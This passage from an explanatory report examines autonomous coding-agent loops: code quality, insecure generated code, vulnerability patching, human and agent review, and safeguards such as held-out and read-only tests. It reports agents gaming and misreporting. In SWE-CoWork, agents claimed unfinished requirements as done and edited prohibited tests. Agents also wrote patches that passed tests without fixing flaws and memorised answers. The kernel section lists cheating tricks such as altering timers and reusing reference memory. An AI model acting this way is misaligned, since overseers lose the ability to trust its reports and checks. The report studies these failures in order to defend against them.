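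The cleaner code passed slightly fewer tests. With GPT-5.5, it passed 11 fewer of the 196 steps, though some of that drop may be due to chance. A second prompt, which made the agent plan before coding, improved quality less and lowered the strict pass rate more, by an average of 3.6 points compared with 2.4 for the first. Both prompts raised the cost per step by about 12%. A loop that kept whichever version passed more tests would therefore tend to drop the instructions that made the code cleaner, as Langfuse's loop dropped its approval step.

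### Working code with known flaws

Unlike maintainability, security can fail because of a single line of code. If a program inserts a user's text directly into a database command, an attacker can enter text that the database runs as part of the command. This flaw is called SQL injection, and a test that searches for an ordinary phrase such as "blue shirt" will not reveal it.

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report published a test of Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 coding tasks, each of which invites a particular flaw. The tasks came from two benchmarks, CyberSecEval, which uses short pieces of code, and SusVibes, which uses real open-source projects that once had the vulnerability in question. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 83% to 95% of the answers worked, but only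 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw. An earlier generation of models had produced working answers 44% to 61% of the time.

Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, initiated and paid for the study. The summary of Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* states that the researchers kept full control of the design and conclusions. It also describes the main result differently, saying that 24% to 36% of *working* code was secure. If so, between about 20% and 34% of all answers were both working and secure, which barely changes the conclusion.

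The funder had an obvious interest in an alarming result, but others had found the same pattern. When Songwen Zhao and colleagues introduced the SusVibes benchmark, the best agent they tested produced working code on 57% of tasks and secure code on 11.8%. Security scores on SusVibes may be too high, because Endor Labs, another security vendor, reports in *Recall, Not Reasoning* that some agents passed by remembering the published fix.

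The benchmark tasks were chosen because a specific mistake is easy to make in each one. That isn't true of most changes to most programs, so none of these percentages is the flaw rate of ordinary code.

#### Knowing the defence and leaving it out

Kabanov found that the models could usually name the right defence when asked directly. In several cases, a model described the defence in its planning notes and then wrote vulnerable code anyway. In one of the tests, the model with the most working code had the worst security.

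Telling a model to follow good security practice improved the results on real projects by only 1 to 8 points. Telling it to reason harder didn't help security and halved the number of working solutions. More structured steps worked better. Requiring the model to write a threat model first (a list of ways somebody might attack the code) raised the share of working and secure answers to 43–49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%, at four to five times the cost of generating the code alone.

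Newer models write somewhat more secure code. Veracode, which sells security testing, regularly has models write code without security instructions and checks it for four kinds of flaw. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, reports that the average pass rate rose from 56% in July to 62% in October. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored highest, at 73%. Models were already good at avoiding SQL injection and weak cryptography, and their results there barely changed. The pass rate for cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code in a page that other people open, rose from 15% to 18%. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from the fourth flaw, log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's records.

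Specialisation made almost no difference in Veracode's summer edition, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*. Models built for programming averaged 51%, and general-purpose models averaged 52%.

### Patches that block one attack

Automated loops should be better suited to repairing known vulnerabilities than to avoiding unknown ones, because a known vulnerability often has a working exploit. The loop can run that exploit after every attempted fix to check whether the exploit still works.

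In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, which sells security software, tested this kind of repair in the summer of 2026. They used six serious, recently disclosed vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. Each needed a fix that touched several files, functions or code paths. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each tried writing a patch in one go, iterating with a validator, and exploring freely. With nine prompts and 20 attempts at each combination, this produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the agent seemed to have looked up the official fix.

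1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the overall results:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but changed the program's behaviour in other ways | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

Correct guidance about the cause and the fix raised the first figure to 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. A loop that writes its own diagnosis and passes it to the next session could therefore do harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

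More than a third of the patches that did fix the vulnerability were fragile. Spring AI, for example, passed users' text to a component that could execute it as code. Both models often filtered out the dangerous characters instead of replacing the component with a restricted one, which was the right fix. The filter may stop the example attack, but another input could get through. This is the same kind of repair as the guards in `is_expired`. Without the fragile patches, only about 17% remained, according to Hoodlet in eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*.

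#### Whether a validator helped

The 26% figure combines all three ways of working, so it can't show whether iterating against a validator helped. 1Password leaves the question of whether stronger verification would change the outcome to further research.

Mierczuk and colleagues describe patches that closed only some of the vulnerable paths, and guard code that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. These failures suggest that a simple validator that reruns one exploit would accept both kinds of patch.

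Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) has clearer evidence on this point because people judged the patches by hand. It cites an earlier evaluation in which Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly fixed 33 of 63 vulnerabilities. About 62% of the patches that compiled, passed the tests and prevented the crash when it was replayed were correct. Agents had improved by 2026, but the team still needed a separate category for patches that passed every automated check but did not fix the vulnerability.

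#### Disputes about the FLAWED figures

The 26% has drawn heavy criticism, some of which suggests that it is too low. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or prohibited testing. The agents also ran at default reasoning settings. In that review, 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the exploit supplied with the task. Trail of Bits isn't neutral either, since it was OpenAI's partner in a patching project (Hussain, 2026, *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*).

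Wheeler rightly treats the 86% as an upper limit, because blocking the supplied exploit is like passing a visible test. The difference between 86% and 26% resembles a reward hacking gap but doesn't properly measure one, because the two figures cover different sets of patches and the 26% depends on unreliable grading.

The grading errors suggest that 26% may be too high. Claude and GPT graded the patches, including their own. Flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), citing the paper, notes that the grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux task, 248 of 783 patches reintroduced a known bug, and the graders caught 24 of them. The graders' answer key was the kernel maintainers' first official fix, which contained the same mistake.

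The missing human baseline matters because these were hard repairs, and nobody knows how often an experienced programmer would have got them right at the first attempt. The exact success rate is therefore doubtful. The evidence for the fragile fixes is stronger, because anyone can see them in the published patches.

### How much of this is about loops

Most of the security evidence concerns generated code in general. Veracode tested models on single requests, and Kabanov's strongest remedy was a fixed sequence of planning, coding and review. Neither study ran an outer loop that kept changing a program until a score improved. Both show that working code can be insecure, but not that looping makes code less secure.

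A loop can make more changes in the same time, which gives it more chances to introduce a security flaw. If 2% of changes introduced a flaw and a loop merged 100 changes that nobody read, the chance of at least one flaw would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The same arithmetic applies to human programmers, but they take much longer to make 100 changes, and somebody usually looks at them.

SlopCodeBench comes closer to a real loop, since the agent repeatedly builds on its own work in fresh sessions. The agents had no visible tests and no score, so the decline in their code came from repeated extension rather than from a keep rule that favoured bad changes. An autoresearch loop would have the same decline, plus any harm from selecting on the score. No experiment described here has measured the two effects together.

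Ronacher writes about actual loops and plausibly explains how they make code worse, but he has no measurements. The best-supported conclusion is that programs tend to become longer and more tangled when agents repeatedly extend them. Optimising against tests probably speeds this up, given how the keep rule works, but this is an inference.

### Measuring quality inside the loop

If a loop improves whatever it measures, a developer could have it measure code quality too. *SlopCodeBench and Code Quality Degradation* (2026) proposes quality rules for Codex. No file may have more than three functions with a complexity above 10. The agent must immediately move any duplicated block of more than five lines into shared code. If a new feature doesn't fit the existing design, the agent has to restructure the code first, in a separate commit, and run the tests before and after adding the feature.

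These rules are sensible, and the results of the anti-slop prompt suggest that agents would follow them to a useful extent. A script can enforce the numerical rules, which would make complexity a guardrail metric, a second measurement that must not get worse. The limit of three complex functions per file wouldn't have stopped the 240-line `main()`, because it counts as only one. A cap of 10 on each function's complexity would have rejected it at the first step, when its complexity was already 13.

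A cap like that is also a proxy. An agent could split that function into thirty small ones that pass the same seven variables around. Erosion would fall to zero, but a reader would have to follow thirty pieces instead of one. A rule against duplication can lead an agent to merge two blocks that only happen to look alike, so that a later change to one breaks the other. Erosion also had almost no relation to success at the next step, so a loop that pushed it down hard would be optimising something with little proven value.

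The repaired `is_expired` would pass all of these checks. It has half the permitted complexity and no duplicated lines. A security scanner can recognise a database command that includes raw user input, because that pattern looks much the same in every program. It would not flag the fallback to the current time, which looks like ordinary code and is a flaw only because of what the function is for.

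A reviewing model might notice problems that the tests miss. The best combination in Kabanov's study included such a review, but about half the answers were still broken or insecure. Developers can repeat the review or use a different model, but each pass adds to the cost, and the loop will still accept the code if the reviewer reports no problems.

Quality checks work best when somebody can state exactly what must always be true. "Logins expire after an hour, including those with missing or damaged records" is easy to test once a person has thought of it. A database rule that every login must have a numeric creation time is stronger. It would have stopped the import script at the first bad record, before the loop had a crash to repair, as long as the agent couldn't remove the rule.

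## What human review catches, and the dispute over removing it

A person reading the four repairs to `is_expired` might have asked why login records kept arriving without a usable creation time, a question that no test of the function could have prompted.

A reviewer can ask whether a change is what the developer wanted. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, anyone who opened the demo application could have seen that it did its own sorting instead of using the new library. A reviewer can also object to a change that works but doesn't fit the design, such as one that adds a second way to read settings. Reading changes also helps people find out whether they can still explain the system. If nobody can follow a change after half an hour, the next person to repair that code will struggle to understand it, even if it works today.

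People caught several of the earlier failures through simple inspection. Langfuse's staff found the deleted approval step by reading the loop's changes. Luu exposed FRE's false lead by checking the measurement rather than the engine's code.

### Code that works but isn't ready to merge

The research organisation METR (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The early-2025 agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects couldn't easily use as it stood, because of problems with its test coverage, formatting or general quality. Those agents are now old, so the result is mainly useful as an early sign that code can work and still not be acceptable to a project.

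Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around this difference. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Introducing FrontierCode* whether a project's maintainer, the person who accepts or rejects changes, would merge the agent's work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task gives the agent a copy of a real project and one open issue. Held-out tests and a rubric written by maintainers determine the grade. The rubric covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean builds and style, and the project's own conventions.

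Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter design requirements than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, and Grok 4.7 scored 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison. Six models that scored within 8 points of one another on version 1.1 spanned almost 22 points on version 2.0.

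The 49.1% is an average score, not a merge rate. Each solution earns a weighted score for the rubric items it satisfies, but gets zero if it fails any item that the maintainers consider blocking. For example, if 40 solutions in 100 failed a blocking item and the other 60 averaged 82%, the overall score would be about 49%. Assuming every attempt counts equally, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's solutions must have cleared all the blocking items, since none can score above 100%, and no more than 49.1% can have earned full marks.

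The score combines test results with the rest of the rubric, so it doesn't show how many rejected solutions worked but were badly made. The maintainers also wrote their criteria in advance, whereas a real reviewer can object to something nobody expected.

### Most of the tests, few of the assignments

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues and tested eleven models on 101 assignments, each in a different real project. An agent started with a brief handoff and had to collect the requirements from colleagues and office records, resolve contradictions, and write the software. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

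KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 8 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7. No other model completed more than one. The reference solutions added almost 3,000 lines of code on average, and an assignment counted as complete only if all its tests passed.

Both figures come from private tests, so the gap between 63% and 8% doesn't measure how test results differ from human judgement. Some of the gap is arithmetic. An agent with a 63% chance of meeting each of five or six independent requirements would meet all of them about 8% of the time.

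But that can't be the whole explanation. When Xuan supplied the complete requirements at the start, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose to almost 79%. If the requirements were independent of one another, the completion rate should then have risen to more than a quarter, but it didn't rise at all. This suggests that most assignments contained at least one requirement the agent couldn't meet even with full instructions.

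A similar pattern appeared in Stripe's tests of agents on payment integrations. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that the agents averaged 78.1%, although they cleared all the required checks in fewer than a third of their runs (29.4%). An online shop needs every check to pass, so the average is a poor guide to whether the result is usable.

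In the SWE-CoWork handoff notes, Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. A reviewer who read only the notes would have approved those too. In 15 of 94 assignments that prohibited changes to existing tests, agents changed or deleted test code, which a reviewer could spot from the list of edited files.

The language model GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the colleagues, and real ones might have been more or less helpful. Opus sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. It never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait.

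### Too much to read, and too little wrong with it

Shopify's agents changed 1.4 million lines in an average week. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading them all would have taken almost 90 people working full time.

Maintainers can be swamped even if they don't use agents. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher points to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. As far as he knows, AI doesn't play a large part in curl's core development, but its maintainers are overwhelmed by reports, most of which are now AI-generated.

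Agents' mistakes are also rare enough to make reviewers careless. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten coding agents on requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agents completed 95% of the requests when given them one at a time. A reviewer would see about 19 sound changes for each faulty one, and after a long run of sound changes would be tempted to approve the next at a glance. At that rate, however, a series of 20 changes would have a 64% chance of containing at least one fault.

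Cuadron and Gupta describe human verification as the bottleneck and cite three papers from 2026 on teams whose review of agents' work is already declining, though they didn't measure reviewers' attention themselves. Teams can respond by approving changes that nobody has read properly. The record then shows a human approval, which may be worse than no approval if colleagues rely on it.

Careful experts also miss things. In 1Password's study of security patches, the kernel maintainers' first fix for the Linux vulnerability contained a bug. So the comparison should be with the review that a team can sustain, which may be hurried and incomplete.

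### Agents as reviewers

One way to deal with the volume is to have another agent read the changes, but the ten models that Cuadron and Gupta tested as reviewers were right only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Each model judged 2,180 finished implementations without being told who had written them. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one written by the same model for the same request.

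The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

Suppose 20 changes in 100 are wrong. A lenient reviewer that rejects 15% of wrong changes and 9% of correct ones would stop 3 of the 20 wrong changes and about 7 of the 80 correct ones. A strict reviewer that rejects 56% of wrong changes and 50% of correct ones would stop about 11 wrong changes, but also 40 correct ones. If half the changes were wrong, both reviewers would judge correctly 53% of the time.

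These were hard cases, because the agents that wrote the faulty code had already checked it and submitted it as complete. A reviewing agent can still catch more obvious faults. Codex found a flaw in Zarar's email test, and the model that reviewed programs in EvilGenie was good at recognising clear cheating. But a loop that merges whatever a second agent approves will merge many of the mistakes the first agent missed.

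Formal approval procedures don't fix this. In *SWE-Team-Bench*, Wang, Yuan and Jiang (2026) had teams of four or five agents resolve software issues, with the evidence, tools and authority to approve divided among each team's members. Teams often reviewed, approved and tested patches that then failed the benchmark's official tests. Some teams produced correct patches without completing the procedure.

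#### Why a team may check less than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates why a team of agents can act less safely than a single agent using the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program to identify which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose how much to compromise on each goal.

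In the team version, a manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from its result on the other task.

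Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders. When they controlled for these behaviours across the models, 84% of the single agent's advantage disappeared. The explanation fits the news task less well, because there the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

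More review did not reliably help. The researchers had dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager approve each piece of work. They then repeated all three arrangements with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, but the arrangements were still unreliable.

Putting one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, helped more. On the sepsis task, this safety lead worked with three of the five models and had mixed results with the other two. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written safety specification from the manager. Even then, Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind the single agent on the news task.

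All the models were from Anthropic, and the software experiments measured how agents balanced two conflicting goals, not how many bugs they caught. Still, the result is a warning for loops that combine partial checks. Once the tests and a reviewing agent have approved a change, a human reviewer could likewise assume that somebody has already looked at the whole. The study didn't test people, but this seems likely enough that a team should name the person responsible for reviewing the whole change.

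#### What one rejection is worth

Cuadron and Gupta also had agents work through chains of 20 requests. Each request started in a fresh session on the code the previous one had left, much as in a Ralph loop. Working alone, the agents finished 51% of the chains with every hidden test passing. Requests that followed an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often, partly because those requests were harder.

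The researchers then added a single message after each failed request, which told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to make a repair. Completion rose to 59%. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke, by 3 to 9 points.

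Hidden tests triggered these messages, and a tired person would miss some of the failures the tests caught. But a person can explain what went wrong, and for GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as rejecting the work three times without explanation. Occasional false alarms did little harm. Randomly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points.

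The timing of a review therefore matters as much as its thoroughness. A developer may gain more from trying out a feature for ten minutes before the loop builds on it than from carefully reading all 20 changes the next morning.

### Whether to read every change

Cherny's and Steinberger's famous statements were about prompts, and neither told developers to stop reading code. But when a developer's job is to write loops, reviewing every change soon becomes the slowest part, and there is a serious case for stopping the reviews.

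A better test protects every later change, whereas reading a change improves only that one. If people must read everything, the agents can work no faster than the readers. Developers also rely every day on compiler-generated machine code that nobody has read. Ronacher dislikes where this leads, but he accepts that speed and quick experimentation matter enormously for a lot of software. He expects some startups to do with five people what used to take fifty, and wonders whether the method matters if the users are happy.

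The comparison with compilers is the weakest part of this case. A compiler translates a program that somebody wrote and can read, whereas a loop makes many decisions that nobody wrote down. The argument about tests is better, but tests catch only the failures somebody foresaw. Even Carlini's careful tests for Claude's C Compiler didn't reveal that it accepted invalid programs.

Dex Horthy, whose early experiments with Ralph loops had mixed results, now firmly opposes unattended agents. He bases his case on the SlopCodeBench results and a failed experiment at his company, HumanLayer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's article *Dex Horthy*. The article calls HumanLayer "the argument made into a company", so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

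Ronacher considers how long the code has to last, or whether the job is a translation that somebody can verify, more important than whether a harness can measure the goal mechanically. He accepts a rough signal, even another model's opinion, to guide an experiment whose code he will throw away. For lasting code, he wants to be able to explain the system to another person without first asking a model. The rule is sensible, but it depends on developers throwing the experiments away, and prototypes often become products.

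Osmani is more willing to use loops for everyday work, despite his reservations. He has one subagent produce an idea and a different one check it, and he likes the separate evaluator in Claude Code's `/goal`. Separating the roles removes one source of bias, but Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that a second agent without better evidence adds little protection. The Codex automations he describes send runs that find something to an inbox for a person to see, and archive runs that find nothing. This saves a lot of reading, but it also hides any run that missed something it should have found.

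Kenny gives agents authority over turns and people authority over rounds. A turn is a step in the agent's work. A round closes one gap in the product, such as a request that appears to succeed but saves nothing. The agent fixes every layer involved, adds a check, and sends the same request again. People set the goal and write or approve the requests. They also decide on any change that crosses a boundary, while the loop may only collect evidence and propose the change. Some results need a person's judgement because no mechanical score captures them. Kenny treats a model's judgements of screenshots only as evidence until its rankings agree with repeated human rankings.

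This is the most practical of the four positions for code that has to last. It leaves people with a manageable number of decisions, and it tests each piece of behaviour before the next round builds on it. But Kenny doesn't compare it with other methods. A person who decides only what crosses a boundary can also miss that the code inside has become as tangled as the programs in SlopCodeBench, so somebody still has to read some of that code.

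### Code that nobody understands

Ronacher worries that if loops write, review and repair a program, the people who own it may lose the ability to understand it without a model. This concern would remain even if agents produced code with no defects, though most of the other objections to leaving the code unread would disappear.

He asks what such a team would do if trade restrictions cut off the most powerful models or they became too expensive. He already sees people merging code they can't fully explain, and people who can't write a bug report or discuss a problem without a model's help. He thinks some codebases are now built on the assumption that machines will help maintain them.

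One good reply is that many large systems were beyond any one person's understanding long before language models. Ronacher himself compares the engineers who maintain them to doctors, who observe symptoms and try remedies. Another is that developers have always depended on tools, and he remembers paying for compilers. But a compiler keeps working once it is paid for, while a hosted model is a running expense, and the supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. A team can protect itself against losing access by keeping a model it can run on its own machines, but that wouldn't help anybody understand the code.

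A team that refuses to use loops still faces the pressure, because attackers and security researchers will run loops against its software. Ronacher expects defenders to need machines at least to sort and reproduce the resulting reports. An engineer who understands the system can tell which reports matter and which repairs would only hide the cause.

Better tests could make this problem worse, because people have less reason to open code that never fails. An accurate reviewing agent wouldn't solve it either, because the team learns nothing when an agent reads the code. This hardly matters for a short-lived script. For a payment system, a team could regularly have an engineer explain or repair part of it without an agent, and treat the engineer's failure to do so as a fault in the system, even if every test passes.

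## Test designs and rules that limit the damage

Developers have to build immediate protection against bad changes into the loop's setup, because having an engineer who can explain the payment system won't stop the loop from accepting one. Writing better visible tests is the obvious first step, but SpecBench's coverage experiment gave mixed results, so the other safeguards matter too. Some of them have good evidence behind them, while others are little more than common sense.

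### Five rules from the recitation study

Askarbekuly and colleagues drew five rules from their own failures. Codex had memorised answers, and agents had found or left information outside their own runs.

Holding out test cases guards against memorised and overfitted solutions. The developer splits the cases once, before the loop starts, and puts some of each rare kind in both parts. Someone other than the agent then scores the finished program on the part the loop never used. Luu found that FRE was slow the first time he ran his held-out benchmarks.

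A small held-out set can give false reassurance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop with 81 cases to optimise against and 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases and 10.5 on the 19. The paper treats the similar rise as evidence of a general gain, but a 10.5-point rise on 19 cases is only two more passes, which could easily be luck. Even with 100 held-out cases and a true pass rate of 80%, the measured rate would have a standard error of 4 points. The paper sensibly skips the held-out set when there are fewer than twenty cases in total.

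Correct answers in feedback are the easiest thing for an agent to copy, so a failure report can leave them out and show only the input and the program's own output. This suits tasks scored on data, like the recitations, but is awkward for ordinary unit tests, where the agent often needs the expected value to find the bug. An agent can still find answers more slowly by changing its answer for one recording, seeing whether the score moves, and keeping the guesses that work. Rounding the score makes this harder.

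Isolating runs stops an agent from using work from another attempt. Each run gets a fresh copy of the project with a single commit and no old logs, other branches or test data. Askarbekuly and colleagues want the set-up itself to enforce this, because an agent will use whatever information it can reach. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a case study in combining forecasts, describes held-out data that the researchers assembled only after the search had ended. It also suggests disabling internet access, since an agent could otherwise download the data itself. The rule applies to separate runs that a developer wants to compare, not to every session in a Ralph loop, because each session needs the files the last one left.

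Agents can carry information from one run to the next in long-term memory, global settings or an online account. The developer audits these memory channels after every run and never reuses a directory path. Claude's notes to "future runs" did no harm only because the paths were always new. An audit can miss channels the developer doesn't know about, and a product update may add one.

Reporting the components of a score shows when the total depends on very few cases, as it did when one recording added 0.5. Askarbekuly and colleagues also recommend writing down predictions beforehand, so that nobody can explain away a surprising result later. Reporting a weak component doesn't fix it, though, and adding a check to improve it can make the total score worse. When the researchers combined the two agents' programs and rejected a recording if either program did, the held-out score worsened from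 0.079 to 0.098 because the combination rejected genuine recitations.

Most of the evidence for these rules comes from using them all together. A collaborator later ran two other tools, Cursor and Antigravity, three times each in the redesigned set-up, and none of the six programs contained memorised ids. But neither tool had been run in the original set-up, so their programs might not have contained memorised ids there either.

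### How a held-out set wears out

Picking the version with the best held-out result favours lucky results, so the chosen result tends to overstate how well that version performs, just as the fastest of many noisy timings tends to overstate speed. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), which describes a loop for improving robot controllers, puts the overstatement at 9.8 percentage points for the best of 27 results from 100 trials each.

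Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, identify three ways reusing a test set produces false gains. The loop picks the luckiest of several candidates, tests many times, and adapts later candidates to earlier results. Standard statistical corrections handle the first two but not the third, because they are valid only if nobody used the test set to choose the candidates. Once a loop has kept a change because it did well on certain cases, every later version carries some information about those cases, even if the agent never reads them.

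In an experiment to measure the effect, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts forest cover. Each of 30 runs lasted 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 evaluation cases. Every accepted change was then checked on 50,000 other cases. When the loop simply kept the best-scoring candidate, 75 of about 390 accepted changes brought no real improvement. With 10,000 evaluation cases, 71 of about 426 still brought none.

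Their own method, REUSE, tells the search only whether it accepted a candidate, and demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. It starts with an overall error budget α, the permitted chance of accepting even one false improvement in the whole run. In round t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets this share:

α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

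C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place the p earlier acceptances among the previous rounds. The powers of K account for which candidate won each time. The formula is so strict because it allows for every history that could have led to the current candidates.

REUSE then counts wins, the cases that only the new version gets right, and losses, the cases that only the old version gets right. With a budget of 5%, eight candidates and half of each share used for this test, a candidate in round 1 passes with 11 wins and no losses. In round 100, after three accepted changes, a candidate needs 53 wins and no losses. Such a result would be rare in a project with 300 held-out tests.

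REUSE accepted no false improvements, but accuracy improved about as much as with the simple rule (7.02 points against 7.04). It needed only 3.2 accepted changes per run, compared with 13, which may be the more useful difference for a coding loop because a reviewer would have about a quarter as many changes to read.

A test set can also wear out slowly under repeated use. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude Opus optimise models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred iterations each. The agent saw only its validation score, and they found no overfitting. When they replaced the score with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", the results were as good or slightly better on all eight datasets. But when they gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means, validation results were more than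 10% better than held-out ones at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Their explanation is that good strategies in machine learning are short. A new agent could usually match the original agent's result from a 32-token description, which is too short to include quirks of the validation data. Code full of special cases might not compress so well. The validation sets also had at least 5,000 examples, far more than the number of tests in most projects.

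It therefore makes sense to use one held-out set for choosing between versions and another for the final judgement. *VERSE* (2026) describes a loop that gives its optimiser useful feedback on which validation tasks the last edit fixed or broke. The paper acknowledges that validation accuracy can then overstate test accuracy, so it also reports results on a separate test set and on newer tasks. Regularly replacing some of the cases also helps. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) compares this with computerised exams, which control how often candidates see each question.

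### Read-only tests and code checks

Making the tests and scoring script read-only stops an agent from passing by weakening or editing them. The most reliable method is to have the outer loop run its own clean copies of both, outside the agent's workspace. Written instructions are weaker because an agent could ignore them. For example, the loop in *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), which searches for faster ways to calculate the shapes of molecules, uses an instruction file to prohibit changes to the evaluator and molecule sets.

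Kenny sorts files into three groups. The agent may change "free" files, may only suggest changes to "propose" files, and may not touch "frozen" files, which include the approved requests, test data and scoring rules. It can add a check for a failure it has seen, but it can't weaken existing checks. It can't change a feature and how that feature is measured in the same round, because it would then be grading its own work.

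Locking the tests also preserves any mistakes in them, so the agent needs a way to report a wrong test and stop. Locking them doesn't prevent memorisation, as the recitation study showed.

Code checks look for known tricks in the program itself. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, a November paper, describe the checks they used when agents wrote GPU kernels. Before compiling a program, the harness inspects its structure and rejects it if it does any of the following:

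- contains no custom kernel, or leaves all the work to existing libraries
- alters the timing functions, the reference program or the evaluation code
- changes its input data in place
- starts background work, or postpones work until after the timer stops

Other protections apply while the program runs. A kernel that requests memory without filling it might receive memory that still holds the reference program's correct answer, and so pass without computing anything. The harness prevents this by keeping the reference output in place until the comparison ends. It also restores the required numerical precision before timing the reference, so a kernel can't look faster by slowing the reference down. Tam and colleagues put similar rules in the prompt but don't rely on the prompt to enforce them.

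The experiment compared ways of managing an agent's memory and used the same safeguards throughout, so it doesn't show how much cheating those safeguards prevented. A list of known tricks will also miss new ones.

### Guardrail metrics with fixed limits

To set up a guardrail metric, such as memory use, the developer measures it on the original program, sets a limit, and has the loop reject any version that exceeds the limit, however good its score.

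The limit should be relative to the original program. If each change may use 2% more memory than the version before it, 50 changes can raise memory use to 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7 times the original. The guardrail should also be separate from the main score. In Langfuse's weighted score, a gain on one part could offset a loss on another, which a fixed limit prevents.

Kenny calls such checks the "floor". They preserve what the software already does, while a separate measure indicates what to improve. If the test environment is broken, his harness records no score, so a database outage, for example, doesn't lead the agent to start repairing code.

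There is little direct evidence that guardrails work. Liquid's 974 unit tests served as one, and the speed gain largely held up, but nobody ran the same loop without them. Guardrails can fail in fairly predictable ways. An agent may use everything a limit allows, so a developer should allow 10% extra memory only if that increase is acceptable. Each guardrail is also a proxy for what the developer wants, as the complexity limits for `main()` showed. Too many guardrails that raise false alarms will block good work. If ten independent guardrails each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless changes, the loop will reject about 40% of those changes.

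### Repeated measurement

To avoid keeping lucky results, the loop should time the old and new versions alternately, several times each, on the same machine. Tam and colleagues used the median instead of KernelBench's usual average because their timings varied too much. The number of repeats should be fixed in advance. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, checking a standard statistical test repeatedly and stopping as soon as the result looked significant raised the rate of false acceptances to 16.1%, about three times the intended rate.

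*PACE* (2026) proposes a test that remains valid however often the loop checks the results. In its experiments, 30% to 100% of the changes accepted by a simple keep-if-better rule were false, and the new test eliminated them. The test also lost some real gains, in one case keeping 78% of an improvement of 0.18.

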